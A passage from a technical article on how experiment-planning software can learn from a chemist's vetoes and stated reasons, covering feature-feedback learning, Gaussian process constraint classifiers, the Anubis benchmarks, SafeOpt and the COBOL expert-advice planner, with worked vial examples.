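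That is exactly her rule. If she had only accepted or rejected experiments, the software would have needed about seven well-chosen questions to find the 110 °C limit to the nearest degree and about seven more to find the 60% limit, even if it already knew which two settings mattered. Most of the reduction in questions comes from the numbers in her explanations, because if she had said only "too hot" and "not as full", the software would still have to search for both limits.

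The general guarantee is at most m² mistakes, provided that the cases fall into m groups, each with a single label, and that any two groups with different labels can be told apart by a single feature. Each group gets at most one rule, each mistake adds one condition to a rule, and no rule collects more than m conditions. For a forbidden region made of b blocks with c conditions each, a variant of the method has a tighter limit of b(c + 1) mistakes. The vial rule is one block with two conditions, so its limit is three. Neither limit depends on how many features the teacher could have named, because the rules contain only features that the teacher did name. Dasgupta and colleagues also ran the method on a list of 101 animals with 21 features each. It made 14 mistakes before it had all seven classes right, although the simulated teacher picked at random among the features that told the two animals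 apart.

Step 2 works only if the planner shows her a vial it predicts she will reject. Otherwise the planner would keep the rule "nothing above 110 °C" permanently, as it would with an overconfident prior.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) shows how much more software can learn from reasons than from labels alone. In its example, every case is an infinite list of zeros and ones, and the correct label is the entry at one unknown position. The software predicts 0 until its first mistake, each time giving the list of all zeros as its similar case. When it is wrong, the teacher has to name a position where the new list has a 1 and the old one a 0, and this teacher only ever names the position that determines the label. The software then knows that position and makes no more mistakes. Without reasons, an opponent who chooses the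 cases can keep infinitely many positions in play and force a mistake every time.

With a finite number of features, the gap is much smaller. If there are 1,000 positions, each mistake can rule out half of those that remain, so careful software that learns from labels alone makes at most nine mistakes. With a million positions, it makes at most 19. Reasons therefore prevent the most mistakes when many features could matter. With three settings on a vial, knowing which setting led to the rejection prevents almost none. It would prevent more in a laboratory that also records the solvent, the batch of vials, the stirrer, the operator and a few hundred other details.

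All of this assumes that the teacher's reasons are correct. Dasgupta and Sabato's *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) was the first analysis of a teacher who sometimes gives a wrong label or a wrong reason, but its bound on the learner's mistakes grew with the square of the number of wrong answers. Sabato's *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) reduced the bound to m(m − 1) + me, where e is the number of wrong answers. Its method is nearly the same as the original method, but it deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, because a correct rule never needs that many.

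Bar Oz and colleagues show that, for any problem of this type, a learner that can be held to d mistakes when every reason is correct can be held to (e + 1)d + e when e answers are wrong. Their method restarts from scratch whenever it has made more than d mistakes since the last restart, which can only happen if at least one answer in that time was wrong. They also show that d is at most bc for a forbidden region of b blocks with c conditions each, which gives a limit of 2 for the vials. One wrong answer raises that limit to 5, and five wrong answers raise it to 17, which is a lot in a campaign with a few dozen reviews.

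They also prove that no method can do much better in general. With labels alone, each wrong answer adds about one mistake, plus a smaller term. With reasons, it can add about d. The proof uses problems from cryptography, where several pieces of information reveal nothing until the last one arrives, and laboratory rules are unlikely to work that way. The direction of the result still makes sense, because software that relies on reasons gains a lot when they are right and loses more when they are wrong. It therefore matters how often experts state their real reasons.

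### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, tested this on 19 chemists with doctorate-level training at three Novartis sites in Switzerland and the United States. Over two months, the chemists looked through about 3,700 fragments (small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs) in eight batches and selected those they would be willing to follow up if a screening test gave a positive result. The instructions were deliberately vague and didn't say how many to select. The researchers put 227 fragments in more than one batch to see whether the chemists repeated their own choices. After the last batch, the chemists filled in a questionnaire about the criteria they had used.

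The chemists disagreed a great deal. One selected 7% of the fragments and another 97%, with an average of 45%. Much of this came from differences in strategy. Those who said they selected only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, while those who said they excluded only the worst accepted 61%. The group reached consensus, defined as three quarters of the chemists making the same choice, on only 8% of the fragments, judging 1% good and 7% bad. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, two chemists scored 0.28 on average. Chemists compared with their own earlier choices scored only 0.52, so part of the disagreement came from individual inconsistency.

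To find out which criteria the chemists had actually used, the researchers trained two kinds of statistical model to predict each person's selections. The models could use 14 types of information, such as size, polarity, the arrangement of rings and ease of synthesis. The researchers counted a type as used only if it clearly improved the predictions. They first checked the procedure on simulated reviewers that followed one to four known criteria and made random errors 5% of the time. It identified the criteria correctly, though one of the two models sometimes added a related criterion that the reviewer had not used.

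The chemists reported using about eight criteria each, but the models needed only about two to predict their choices. The criteria the chemists reported had no statistical relationship to the ones that predicted their choices, while the two models largely agreed with each other. For chemist 3, the best predictor was fragment size, a very simple property that was not among the several criteria that chemist listed. The researchers suggest that some of the chemists may have explained their decisions afterwards by listing what an expert ought to consider.

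Chemist 10 did better, and was the only one who wrote down a list of criteria before the first batch and kept it at hand throughout. Most of the list concerned ring arrangements, which the models detected in the choices, but they did not detect several other criteria that chemist 10 reported. One person is weak evidence that writing criteria down first helps, but doing so takes almost no effort.

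The study also shows how a correct reason can be too coarse. Ring arrangement was the most important criterion for several chemists, but chemists 10 and 16 disagreed about it, with one wanting single or separate rings and the other wanting certain fused rings. Chemist 1 disliked a particular kind of ring atom except in molecules that also contained a carboxylic acid. If chemist 1 had ticked a box for the ring atom, software would have learned too broad a rule, as it would from a chemist who ticks "temperature" and leaves out the fill level.

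It is not clear how far these results apply to vetoes. Every fragment started out as unselected, so a "rejection" often meant only that nobody had picked it. The chemists were choosing promising molecules, not stopping dangerous ones. They gave their criteria once, for thousands of decisions, whereas a chemist who vetoes a vial can give a reason for that vial on the spot. Novartis had also already removed fragments with poor solubility or known undesirable structures. A chemist could sincerely apply a rule against such structures and the models would never detect it, because hardly any fragment in the set would break it. The models would also miss any rule that matters in only one case out of a hundred, as safety rules often do. People are probably better at explaining why they stopped one dangerous run than at describing their taste in molecules, but the study doesn't test that.

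It is sensible to treat a stated reason as evidence that may be wrong. After the chemist's two vetoes, the probability that bursting is her reason is 0.75. Suppose she then picks the code "hazard". If people choose that code 80% of the time when it is true and 15% of the time when another reason is, the probability rises to 0.94. That is higher than it would have been if she had accepted the 40% full vial, and it takes one click. But people may also choose "hazard" because nobody argues with it. If they choose it half the time when their real reason is something else, the probability rises only to 0.83.

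A team can estimate how often experts' stated reasons are wrong or incomplete by testing them against later decisions. A chemist who vetoes a vial as too full should accept the same vial filled to 40%. If she refuses again, her reason was wrong or incomplete, and the planner should keep the veto but drop the explanation.

### Inferring reasons from text

Language models have made free text much easier to use. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds a planner around them. A language model generates a few general questions about the goal before the first experiment and more after each batch of results, and the expert answers in ordinary sentences. The model then predicts, from everything she has written so far, which result in a pair she would prefer. A Gaussian process uses these comparisons to estimate her satisfaction with any setting, and an ordinary acquisition function picks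 the next batch.

One message can settle many pairs at once. If an engineer writes that no gain in accuracy is worth more than an hour of computing time, that sentence ranks every slow result below every acceptable one. The planner does not take the model's decisions as certain. It assumes that the probability of preferring result y to result y′ is

Φ((g(y) − g(y′)) / (√2 λ))

where g is the expert's satisfaction, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ is the amount of noise, which the planner estimates from the data. When two results are equally good the formula gives 50%, and a larger λ means that a single odd comparison has less influence.

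On test problems including a simulated car crash and the thermal comfort of a room, the method did better than planners that accept only comparisons or ratings and language models that choose the experiments themselves. Its advantage was largest when the expert gave little feedback. The model's decisions about pairs also became more accurate as messages accumulated. Here the model only interprets text, and a Gaussian process learns from the data. This arrangement fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that language models ignored shuffled results.

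The method estimates how satisfied the expert would be, which is the wrong kind of output for vetoes. Such an estimate would turn the vial rule into a preference that a large enough uncertainty bonus could outweigh. The method also compares the results of experiments, and a vetoed experiment has none. However, Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that the method can compare settings directly.

The language model would be better used to translate the chemist's sentence into a hard rule of the kind Gryffin accepts. The software can then show her the rule, with two or three vials on each side of its boundary, and ask whether it has classified them correctly. She would notice at once if the model had turned "too hot for a vial this full" into a ban on everything above 110 °C. Until she confirms the rule, it is provisional, like the rules a model drafts before the campaign.

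### A record for one veto

The form below is filled in for the first veto, the vial at 130 °C for 18 hours.

| Field | Example entry | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 130 °C, 80% full, 18 hours | The label is useless without every setting |
| Circumstances | Start at 3 p.m., nobody present after 7 p.m.; solvent and vial batch | Some reasons depend on things the planner does not control |
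| What the reviewer saw | Predicted yield and its uncertainty | A poor prediction may have caused the veto |
| Reviewer and time | Chemist A, Tuesday, 2:40 p.m. | Limits differ between people, and distrust shows up in timing |
| Main reason | Hazard | Decides whether this can become a constraint |
| Other reasons | Unattended overnight | One proposal can break two rules |
| Settings to blame | Temperature and fill level | Narrows the search for the rule |
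| Smallest acceptable change | 60% full at 130 °C, or 110 °C at 80% full | Gives points on the edge of the allowed region |
| In her own words | "Pressure. I'd go lower with a more volatile solvent." | Catches what the other fields leave out |
| Valid until | No end date; ask again if the solvent or the vials change | Keeps temporary reasons from becoming permanent |
| Check | 130 °C, 40% full, 4 hours: accepted | Tests the stated reason against a later decision |

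An empty field should mean that nobody asked. If the chemist considered other reasons and had none, the entry is "none". Otherwise, a chemist in a hurry who skips "settings to blame" would appear to have cleared every setting. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* likewise classes a capability that a paper does not mention as unrecorded rather than absent when it compares laboratories.

The software can fill in the first four rows itself. For a routine veto, the main reason and the settings that caused it are probably enough. The team can keep the full form for her first veto in any part of the range.

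## Learning the forbidden region from accept and reject labels

Many entries in the record will contain little more than the settings, the chemist's answer and a reason code. A planner can still learn from them by training a classifier, a statistical model that estimates how likely she is to accept any vial, including those nobody has proposed yet. The only vetoes that belong in its training data are those for a hazard or an equipment limit.

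### From labels to probabilities

The classifier gives every setting x a score, g(x), called a latent function because nobody observes it directly. The chemist would almost certainly accept a setting whose score is far above zero and reject one whose score is far below zero. The planner models g with a Gaussian process, as it does the yield, so similar settings get similar scores.

A link function turns the score into a probability. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, use the cumulative normal distribution Φ, an S-shaped (or sigmoid) curve that rises from 0 to 1:

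P(accept at x) = Φ(g(x))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 1 gives 84% and a score of 3 gives 99.9%. Bayes' rule then combines the Gaussian process prior with the labels. If yᵢ is +1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection,

p(g | labels) ∝ p(g) × Φ(y₁g(x₁)) × Φ(y₂g(x₂)) × …

This distribution usually has no exact formula, so software approximates it. Gelbart and colleagues draw random samples from it, while the classifier in *Anubis* fits a normal distribution as close to it as possible. If that normal distribution has mean μ_g and variance σ_g² at setting x, the probability of acceptance is

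p(x) = Φ( μ_g(x) / √(1 + σ_g²(x)) )

so greater uncertainty pulls the estimate towards 50%.

With one acceptance and one veto, an exact formula does exist. Suppose the chemist has accepted a vial at 100 °C and vetoed one at 140 °C, both 75% full for 6 hours. (Her earlier run at 60 °C is left out to keep the arithmetic exact.) The prior for g has mean 0, size s = 3 and a length scale of 30 °C. For any two temperatures, let

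r(x, x′) = 0.9 exp(−(x − x′)² / (2 × 30²))

where 0.9 is s²/(s² + 1). Writing a for the accepted vial and v for the vetoed one,

p(x) = ½ + [arcsin r(x, a) − arcsin r(x, v)] / [π − 2 arcsin r(a, v)]

Every vial starts with a 50% probability of being accepted. Similarity to the accepted vial raises that probability, and similarity to the vetoed vial lowers it. At 110 °C, the two arcsines are 1.02 and 0.58 and the denominator is 2.38, so the probability is 0.5 + (1.02 − 0.58)/2.38, or 69%.

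The same formula gives only 52% for a vial at 25 °C, because neither label is near it and the model has no information that cooler vials are safer. It also gives 43% for a vial at 140 °C that is 30% full, if the length scale for the fill level is 30 percentage points. Her rule allows both vials. More labels would correct these estimates, and a model that assumes heat never makes a vial safer would get the cold vial right immediately.

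### Using the probabilities to choose a proposal

The simplest way to use these estimates is to score each setting by its expected improvement times the probability that it is allowed, as Gelbart and colleagues do. The table uses the expected improvements from the earlier example, for vials 75% full.

| Temperature | Probability of acceptance | Expected improvement (points) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
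| 110 °C | 69% | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 120 °C | 50% | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 130 °C | 31% | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 140 °C | 19% | 4.5 | 0.9 |

The classifier lowers the planner's proposal from 130 °C to 120 °C, which is closer to her limit but still breaks her rule. Multiplying expected yield by the classifier's probability always allows a high yield to make up for a doubtful probability.

The planner can prevent that trade by first discarding every setting whose probability of being allowed is below a threshold, then picking the best of the rest. A threshold of 0.6 leaves 110 °C as the best choice in the table. A threshold of 0.9 leaves nothing, because after two labels no vial scores above about 0.83. When no setting passes, Gelbart and colleagues ignore the objective and propose the setting most likely to be allowed.

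Some planners have no classifier and instead record a bad result for each forbidden experiment. This is the default in Atlas, the planning software that contains the Anubis methods, according to its guide, *Optimization with a priori unknown constraints*. In the vial example, the planner would record the worst yield so far, 40%, for the vetoed vial at 140 °C. Its predicted yield at 110 °C would then drop from 66.9% to 62.4%, although the chemist got 67% there. The invented result lowers the predictions for nearby allowed experiments, which matters most when the best allowed experiment lies near the edge of the forbidden region. Gelbart and colleagues found that their method clearly beat this approach when they tuned a program that sorts documents into topics. They explain that a Gaussian process has difficulty with the sudden drops that bad scores create.

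Their method also suits vetoes because it can check the constraint at a setting without measuring the result. It chooses between checking and measuring by comparing how much each should reveal about the best allowed setting, relative to the resources it uses. Asking the chemist about a vial takes a minute, while running it takes hours, so such a planner would ask questions much more often than it ran experiments. In a test on a standard mathematical function with a disc-shaped allowed region, the method made 33 measurements and 17 constraint checks and reached a value of 0.48, where the lowest possible was 0.40.

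### The Anubis benchmarks

In *Anubis*, Hickman and colleagues compared eleven strategies on problems where some experiments fail and return no result. Besides the approaches above, they tested a weighted mix of the acquisition score α(x) and the probability P(x) that the experiment is feasible:

(1 − cᵗ) α(x) + cᵗ P(x)

Here c is the share of experiments that have failed so far, and t is a setting the user chooses. The text describes a larger t as more cautious, but because c is a fraction, a larger t gives the probability less weight and allows more risk.

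Unless stated otherwise, their multiplied and mixed scores also cap probabilities at 0.5. This stops the planner from choosing too many settings close to those already known to work. This cap would be a poor choice for a hazard, because a vial with a 55% chance of being allowed would score as well as one with a 99% chance.

The first tests used mathematical functions, including four with two continuous settings. Each strategy ran 100 campaigns of 100 experiments on each of these functions. The researchers ranked the strategies from 1 (best) to 11 (worst) by how far their best results stayed from the optimum over the campaign. The table gives the range of ranks across the four functions, then results for two chemistry problems. "Searched" is the share of all candidates that a strategy tried before it reached its goal.

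| Strategy | Functions: failed | Functions: average rank | Perovskites: searched / failed | Kinase inhibitors: searched / failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28–56% | 8.2–9.2 | 13.6% / 90% | 50.4% / 27% |
| Ignore failures | 63–94% | 6.6–9.7 | 8.9% / 87% | 7.6% / 33% |
| Enter a bad score | 3–9% | 5.9–7.5 | 4.2% / 80% | 11.9% / 25% |
| Multiply | 6–50% | 4.2–4.6 | 5.0% / 85% | 8.0% / 28% |
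| Mix, t = 1 | 6–51% | 4.1–4.8 | 4.9% / 76% | 10.6% / 33% |
| Cut-off 0.5 | 9–50% | 4.1–5.0 | 4.1% / 75% | 10.9% / 28% |
| Cut-off 0.8 | 7–16% | 3.5–5.0 | 5.8% / 79% | 16.2% / 20% |

On the mathematical functions, the planner that ignored failures kept proposing the same failing experiment, much like the vial planner that keeps returning to hot vials. Entering a bad score gave the fewest failures on three of the four functions, but the strategies with a classifier found good results sooner. On one function, though, about half of the classifier strategies' experiments still failed unless the cut-off was 0.8.

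The perovskite problem was a search for solar-cell materials among 1,276 combinations of ingredients. An earlier computer screening had found only 111 of them stable, and seven of those met both goals for their electronic properties. A cut-off of 0.5 found one of the seven after about 52 tries, of which about 39 failed. The naive method of entering a bad score for each failure did practically as well, with about 54 tries and 43 failures. Hickman and colleagues say the cut-off avoided about 180 failures, but their table implies about 60 compared with ignoring failures. They seem to have applied the difference in failure rates to all 1,276 combinations instead of to the experiments each strategy ran.

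The kinase inhibitors are potential leukaemia drugs, and combining 10 templates with 27 other building blocks gives 270 possible molecules. Chemists had tried to make 96 of them and succeeded with 71, and a model predicted the results for the rest. Only about a fifth of the molecules were infeasible. The planner that ignored failures found the best molecule fastest, after about 21 tries. It could not get stuck because the software never proposes the same molecule twice. With the cut-off of 0.8, the search took about 44 tries. Its failure rate was lower, but it ran twice as many experiments and so had roughly nine failures against seven. In a version with three goals, the strategy of entering a bad score searched 54% of the molecules with a 14% failure rate, while the fastest strategy searched 49% with a 25% failure rate.

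Hickman and colleagues recommend a cut-off of 0.5 or the mix with t = 1 when failures are moderately inconvenient, and a cut-off near 0.8 when they are very inconvenient. They also call 0.8 the most effective choice on heavily restricted problems like the perovskites, but their table does not support this.

These numbers do not carry over directly to vetoes. Each failure in the benchmarks represents an experiment that someone would have had to run, whereas a veto takes a minute of the chemist's time. The simulated failures were also perfectly consistent, while the Novartis chemists often contradicted their own earlier choices. Most importantly, a cut-off of 0.8 allows experiments with a 20% chance of being forbidden, which is tolerable if the danger is a failed synthesis but far too high if a vial may burst.

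### Broken measurements

The same classifier's estimates can be badly wrong if an equipment failure is recorded as a rejection. Suppose the chemist has accepted a vial at 100 °C and another at 90 °C, both 75% full, but the detector breaks during the second run. If the software records the missing yield as a "reject", its estimated probability that a vial at 90 °C is acceptable falls from at least 82%, based on the first acceptance alone, to 41%. At 80 °C, where nobody has objected to a vial, it falls to 31%.

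Entering a yield of zero is no better. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* explains that a model trained on such data estimates a mixture of how well the reaction works and how often the equipment runs it successfully. A lab with better equipment could not use that estimate. The review recommends keeping every run in the record but distinguishing genuine negative results from failed preparations and uninterpretable readings. If the preparation and the detector were sound, a reaction that makes no product is a genuine result and belongs in the yield model.

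The detector fault doesn't change the chemist's answer about the vials, so the label stays "accept" and the yield stays blank. If breakdowns are more common at some settings, for example because thick liquids block the needle, the planner can train a second classifier on the breakdowns. Gelbart and colleagues' score handles several constraints by multiplying the probabilities that each is met. With two classifiers, the planner can also use a strict cut-off for danger and a lenient one for blockages.

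### Setting the cut-off from costs

Gelbart and colleagues leave the required confidence to the user. It can be calculated if the user can say how bad the two possible errors are. Let F be the cost of a false permission (running a forbidden experiment) and M the cost of a false prohibition (giving up an allowed one). If the probability that an experiment is allowed is p, running it has an average error cost of (1 − p)F, and holding it back has an average error cost of pM. Running it is better when

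p > F / (F + M)

| A false permission costs | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| as much as a false prohibition | 0.50 |
| 4 times as much | 0.80 |
| 19 times as much | 0.95 |
| 99 times as much | 0.99 |
| 999 times as much | 0.999 |

The cut-off of 0.8 that Anubis recommends for very inconvenient failures therefore suits a failure four times as bad as a missed opportunity. If a burst vial stops work for 400 hours and skipping an allowed vial delays the campaign by one hour, the cut-off needs to be 0.9975.

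If the chemist reviews every proposal, a forbidden one usually takes her only a minute to veto. Weighed against an hour's delay, that minute gives a cut-off of 1/61, or about 2%, so the planner should hide only the vials she is nearly certain to refuse. But this assumes that she never misses a dangerous one. If she overlooks one in 100, each forbidden proposal wastes about 4 hours on average (1% of 400), and the cut-off rises to 80%.

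The formula also depends on accurate probabilities, and a figure of 0.9975 is very hard to check with a few dozen labels. Some people will object to weighing an injury against hours of delay. Gelbart and colleagues give avoiding a laboratory explosion as an example of a limit that the user should write into the software as a yes-or-no function, because nobody wants to find it by trial and error.

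### Exploring outwards from safe experiments

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for cases where nobody can write down the limit but an instrument can measure how close each experiment comes to it. One of SafeOpt's first applications was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could be painful.

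In the original version, the measured result itself must stay above a threshold h. A later version, SafeOpt-MC, uses separate measurements for safety, as *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes. For the vials, the safety measurement could be the pressure margin, meaning how far the pressure stays below the limit for the glass, with h = 0. The user has to supply at least one setting that is known to be safe. The method then repeats these steps:

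1. Fit a Gaussian process to the safety measurements and compute a lower confidence bound ℓ(x) = μ(x) − √β σ(x) at each safe setting.
2. Add a new setting x′ to the safe set if some safe setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them and L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might give the best result and those that might enlarge the set. Run the most uncertain of them.

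Suppose the sensor is exact, the margin changes by at most 0.1 bar per degree, and a vial 75% full at 90 °C has a margin of 1.5 bar. Every temperature up to 105 °C is then safe at this fill level. If a run at 105 °C shows a margin of 0.4 bar, the safe range extends to 109 °C. The method approaches the limit in shrinking steps and never jumps to 140 °C.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every experiment is safe and the method eventually comes close to the best result it can reach. It cannot reach a good region that lies beyond a dangerous one, because the safe set cannot expand across the dangerous region. The proof requires that the starting settings are safe, that L is correct, that the measurement noise is bounded, and that the user knows a bound B on the function's norm, which measures how much the function varies under the chosen kernel.

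The last requirement causes practical problems. The theorem sets β to 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where t is the number of the experiment, δ is the permitted chance of failure and γ measures how informative the data can be. At the tenth experiment with δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, the second term alone is about 44,600, so the lower bound would be more than 200 standard deviations below the prediction. A laboratory using that value could hardly ever expand its safe set, but it loses the guarantee if it picks a small β for convenience.

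*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that methods of this type cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice while they rely on a bound on the norm. Its alternative, LoSBO, determines the safe set from only the fastest rate of change and a limit on the measurement error. A chemist can estimate both much more easily than B, though a wrong estimate would still be dangerous. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several safety limits and uses the Gaussian process only to steer the search.

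Other recent work improves the uncertainty bounds. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers more general measurement noise, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for each iteration with new bounds. Both still need a safe starting set. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts the width of the safety interval based on how often earlier experiments broke the limit. In the vial example, vetoes could perhaps replace these violations.

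In SafeOpt and in the less computationally demanding method of *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), the safe set can never shrink. This is reasonable if the limit is a fixed property of the equipment. But if the chemist switches to a more volatile solvent, the planner has to start again from a new safe set, because the old one may include vials that would now burst.

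### When a person supplies the labels

SafeOpt's steps depend on numerical feedback, but a person usually gives only a yes or no. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, show how much information this loses. If a pressure margin falls linearly, values of 1.5 bar at 90 °C and 0.4 bar at 105 °C put the limit near 110 °C. Two acceptances at the same temperatures fit a limit of 106 °C or 150 °C equally well.

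One response is to collect the person's verdict after the run. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) has users compare how well the executed actions performed and grade each one for safety. CrashPBO, from *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026), lets users report a crash, which may be a physical failure or just a result they strongly dislike. It then ranks every crashed run below every successful one. This reduced crashes by 63% on synthetic functions, but it doesn't guarantee safety, and the definition of a crash excludes damage the system cannot recover from.

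A classifier can also guide cautious exploration by allowing runs only where even a low estimate of g is above zero. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) used a Gaussian process classifier to separate safe from unsafe regions and proved an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Bennett and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee by assuming that the true rule belongs to a known family. Their software keeps every rule in the family that fits the labels so far. It takes an action only if all of these rules allow it, and asks about an action if some allow it and others forbid it.

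Suppose the planner is given the form of the chemist's rule, "nothing more than b% full above a °C", but not the values of a and b. She vetoed 140 °C at 75% full, so b must be below 75. She accepted 100 °C at the same fill level, so a must be at least 100. Every vial up to 100 °C is therefore allowed, however full, and these vials make up 60% of the planner's range. Vials at least 75% full at 140 °C or more are forbidden, and they make up another 1.5%. The planner needs her labels only for the remaining 38.5%.

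The Gaussian process classifier gave a vial at 25 °C a 52% chance from the same two labels. All the additional certainty comes from the assumed form of the rule. If the chemist also refuses anything over 85% full because the liquid would touch the cap, the planner will run a vial 90% full at 100 °C without asking her. Bennett and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the family contains the true rule, the software always has a safe action available, and every label is correct.

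A chemist's large advantage over a pressure sensor is that she can judge a reaction before anyone runs it. A sensor can reveal the danger at 140 °C only if someone heats a vial to 140 °C, so SafeOpt has to extend the range it tests gradually. A planner that can query the chemist can get a label for 140 °C immediately, and needs to be cautious only about which reactions it runs. However, if she is wrong about when a vial bursts, her labels will be wrong for the same conditions.

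An occasional mistake by the expert affects the two approaches differently. If she accepts 130 °C at 75% full by mistake, strict elimination of rules would treat every vial up to 130 °C as acceptable, at any fill level. The Gaussian process classifier would mainly raise its estimates for similar vials. COBOL, a planner that treats an expert's labels as advice, allows for mistakes more directly. But strict elimination can also expose a mistake. If she later rejects 120 °C at 75% full, no rule in the family fits both answers, and the planner should ask her which one she meant.

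## Treating the expert's judgement as advice that may be wrong

When the chemist rejects a vial at 130 °C because she thinks the product decomposes above 120 °C, she is predicting a result. If the planner treated her veto as a hard rule, it could never test that prediction. It can instead treat the veto as advice, which makes it more likely to choose the experiments she favours but still lets it run the others.

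Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, present a planner called COBOL that works this way. The expert answers "accept" if an experiment seems worth running and "reject" if it doesn't. COBOL assumes that she rejects setting x with probability

P(reject at x) = S(g(x)), where S(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

A score g of 0 gives a 50% chance of rejection, and a score of 1 gives 73%. (Here a high score means rejection is likely, the reverse of the Gaussian process classifier's score.) COBOL keeps as candidates for g all sufficiently smooth functions that fit the expert's answers almost as well as the best one does. At each setting, it records the lowest and highest values of these functions, g_low and g_high, which are far apart when there are few labels.

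### One round of COBOL

Xu and colleagues write the algorithm for minimising a quantity. Turned round for a yield, one round goes as follows.

1. Find the plain candidate, the setting with the highest μ + βσ. This is what the planner would propose without an expert.
2. Find the guided candidate, the setting with the highest μ + βσ − λg_low, where λ is a weight.
3. Add ζ × g_low at the guided candidate to λ, where ζ is a small step size, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.
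4. Check that the guided candidate could still be the best experiment. Its optimistic yield, μ + βσ, must be at least as high as the best pessimistic yield, μ − βσ, found anywhere.
5. Check that the plain candidate is at most η times as uncertain as the guided one. The default for η is 3.
6. If either check fails, run the plain candidate.
7. If both checks pass and the gap between g_low and g_high at the guided candidate is wide, ask the expert. If she accepts, run it. If she rejects, record the label and start the round again without running anything.
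8. If both checks pass and the gap is narrow, run the guided candidate without asking.

The weight λ rises when g_low at the guided candidate is above zero, meaning that a rejection is more likely than not even on the most favourable reading of her past answers. The next guided candidate then moves further towards settings she would accept. The update to λ never compares her answers with the measured yields, so λ doesn't measure how far the planner trusts her. A chemist who is always wrong can raise it as easily as one who is always right. The two checks are what limit trust, and Xu and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't depend on how the planner finds the guided candidate.

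This illustration reuses the two vial results from the first example (40% yield at 60 °C and 65% at 100 °C, with the vial 75% full for 6 hours), with β = 2 and a weight of 20 percentage points of yield. The values of g_low are invented to represent what the planner might have learned from the chemist's earlier answers. They stay at −1 for all cooler vials and above 1 for hotter ones.

| Temperature | Optimistic yield μ + 2σ | g_low | Lowest plausible chance of rejection | Guided score |
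|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 °C | 78 | −1 | 27% | 98 |
| 120 °C | 88 | 0 | 50% | 88 |
| 130 °C | 93 | 0.5 | 62% | 83 |
| 140 °C | 95 | 1 | 73% | 75 |

The plain candidate is 140 °C and the guided one is 110 °C, which her rule allows. The first check passes because the optimistic yield at 110 °C, 78%, is above the best pessimistic yield, the 65% she measured at 100 °C. The second check fails because the uncertainty at 140 °C, 18.0, is more than three times the 5.7 at 110 °C. COBOL therefore runs a vial three-quarters full at 140 °C without asking her, although the chance that she would refuse is at least 73% under its own model.

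### The no-harm guarantee

This behaviour follows from what Xu and colleagues set out to prove. Their theorem concerns regret, the total amount by which the experiments fall short of the best possible one. With high probability, COBOL's regret grows no faster with the number of experiments than that of the plain planner, even if the expert answers every question wrongly on purpose. (A second part of the theorem limits the number of labels the planner needs.)

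The proof depends on the two checks. Whenever COBOL runs a guided candidate, the plain candidate is at most η times as uncertain, so the planner can't have lost much by following the advice. If it keeps running experiments in the region the expert prefers, the uncertainty there shrinks with each result, while the uncertainty at the plain candidate hardly changes because nobody has measured anything near it. Eventually the second check fails and the planner tries the plain candidate, though this takes longer when η is larger.

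"No harm" here means no harm to the rate of convergence, and using the expert's advice can still noticeably worsen results in a short campaign. In the proof, the limit on total regret is 2 + η times the plain planner's limit, or five times at the default setting. (The main text gives the factor as (2 + η)/4, which does not match the proof.) These are worst-case limits, and the results in simulation were much better. Xu and colleagues used a standard test function with four settings and simulated experts ranging from well informed through random to adversarial. Good advice sped up the search, and with adversarial advice the planner eventually did about as well as the plain one.

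There is no matching guarantee that good advice helps. Xu and colleagues argue that a method probably cannot guarantee both, because guaranteeing a gain requires assuming that the expert is right. They offer a variant for people willing to assume this, which searches only settings where g_low is at most zero and drops the checks. By their argument, the limit on regret then shrinks in proportion to the region that remains. The chemist's rule leaves 88% of the vial planner's range, so the guaranteed gain would be modest.

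### Four experts and four electrolytes

The human evidence for COBOL comes from work on lithium-ion batteries. Making and testing a prototype cell takes at least a week, while an expert can judge a proposal in a few seconds to several minutes. Xu and colleagues recruited four experts with post-doctoral knowledge of the field. Each task had three settings, and the goal was to find the mixture with the highest ionic conductivity, which allows faster charging.

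The planners searched smooth functions that the researchers had fitted to published measurements, so no electrolytes were mixed for the study. Each expert labelled 50 random mixtures before seeing any results, and the researchers then used a model fitted to those labels, instead of live review, to judge the planners' proposals. The experts also picked experiments by hand, without a planner, which gave a rough measure of how good their judgement was.

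| Electrolyte | What the experts knew | Experts choosing by hand | COBOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard carbonate mixture | Roughly where the best salt and solvent levels lie | Useful | Better than every other method |
| The same with methyl acetate as one solvent | Unfamiliar solvent, but they could reason from its structure | Better than the plain planner | Better than every other method |
| Polymer with ceramic nanoparticles | New class of material | Worse than random choice | About the same as the plain planner |
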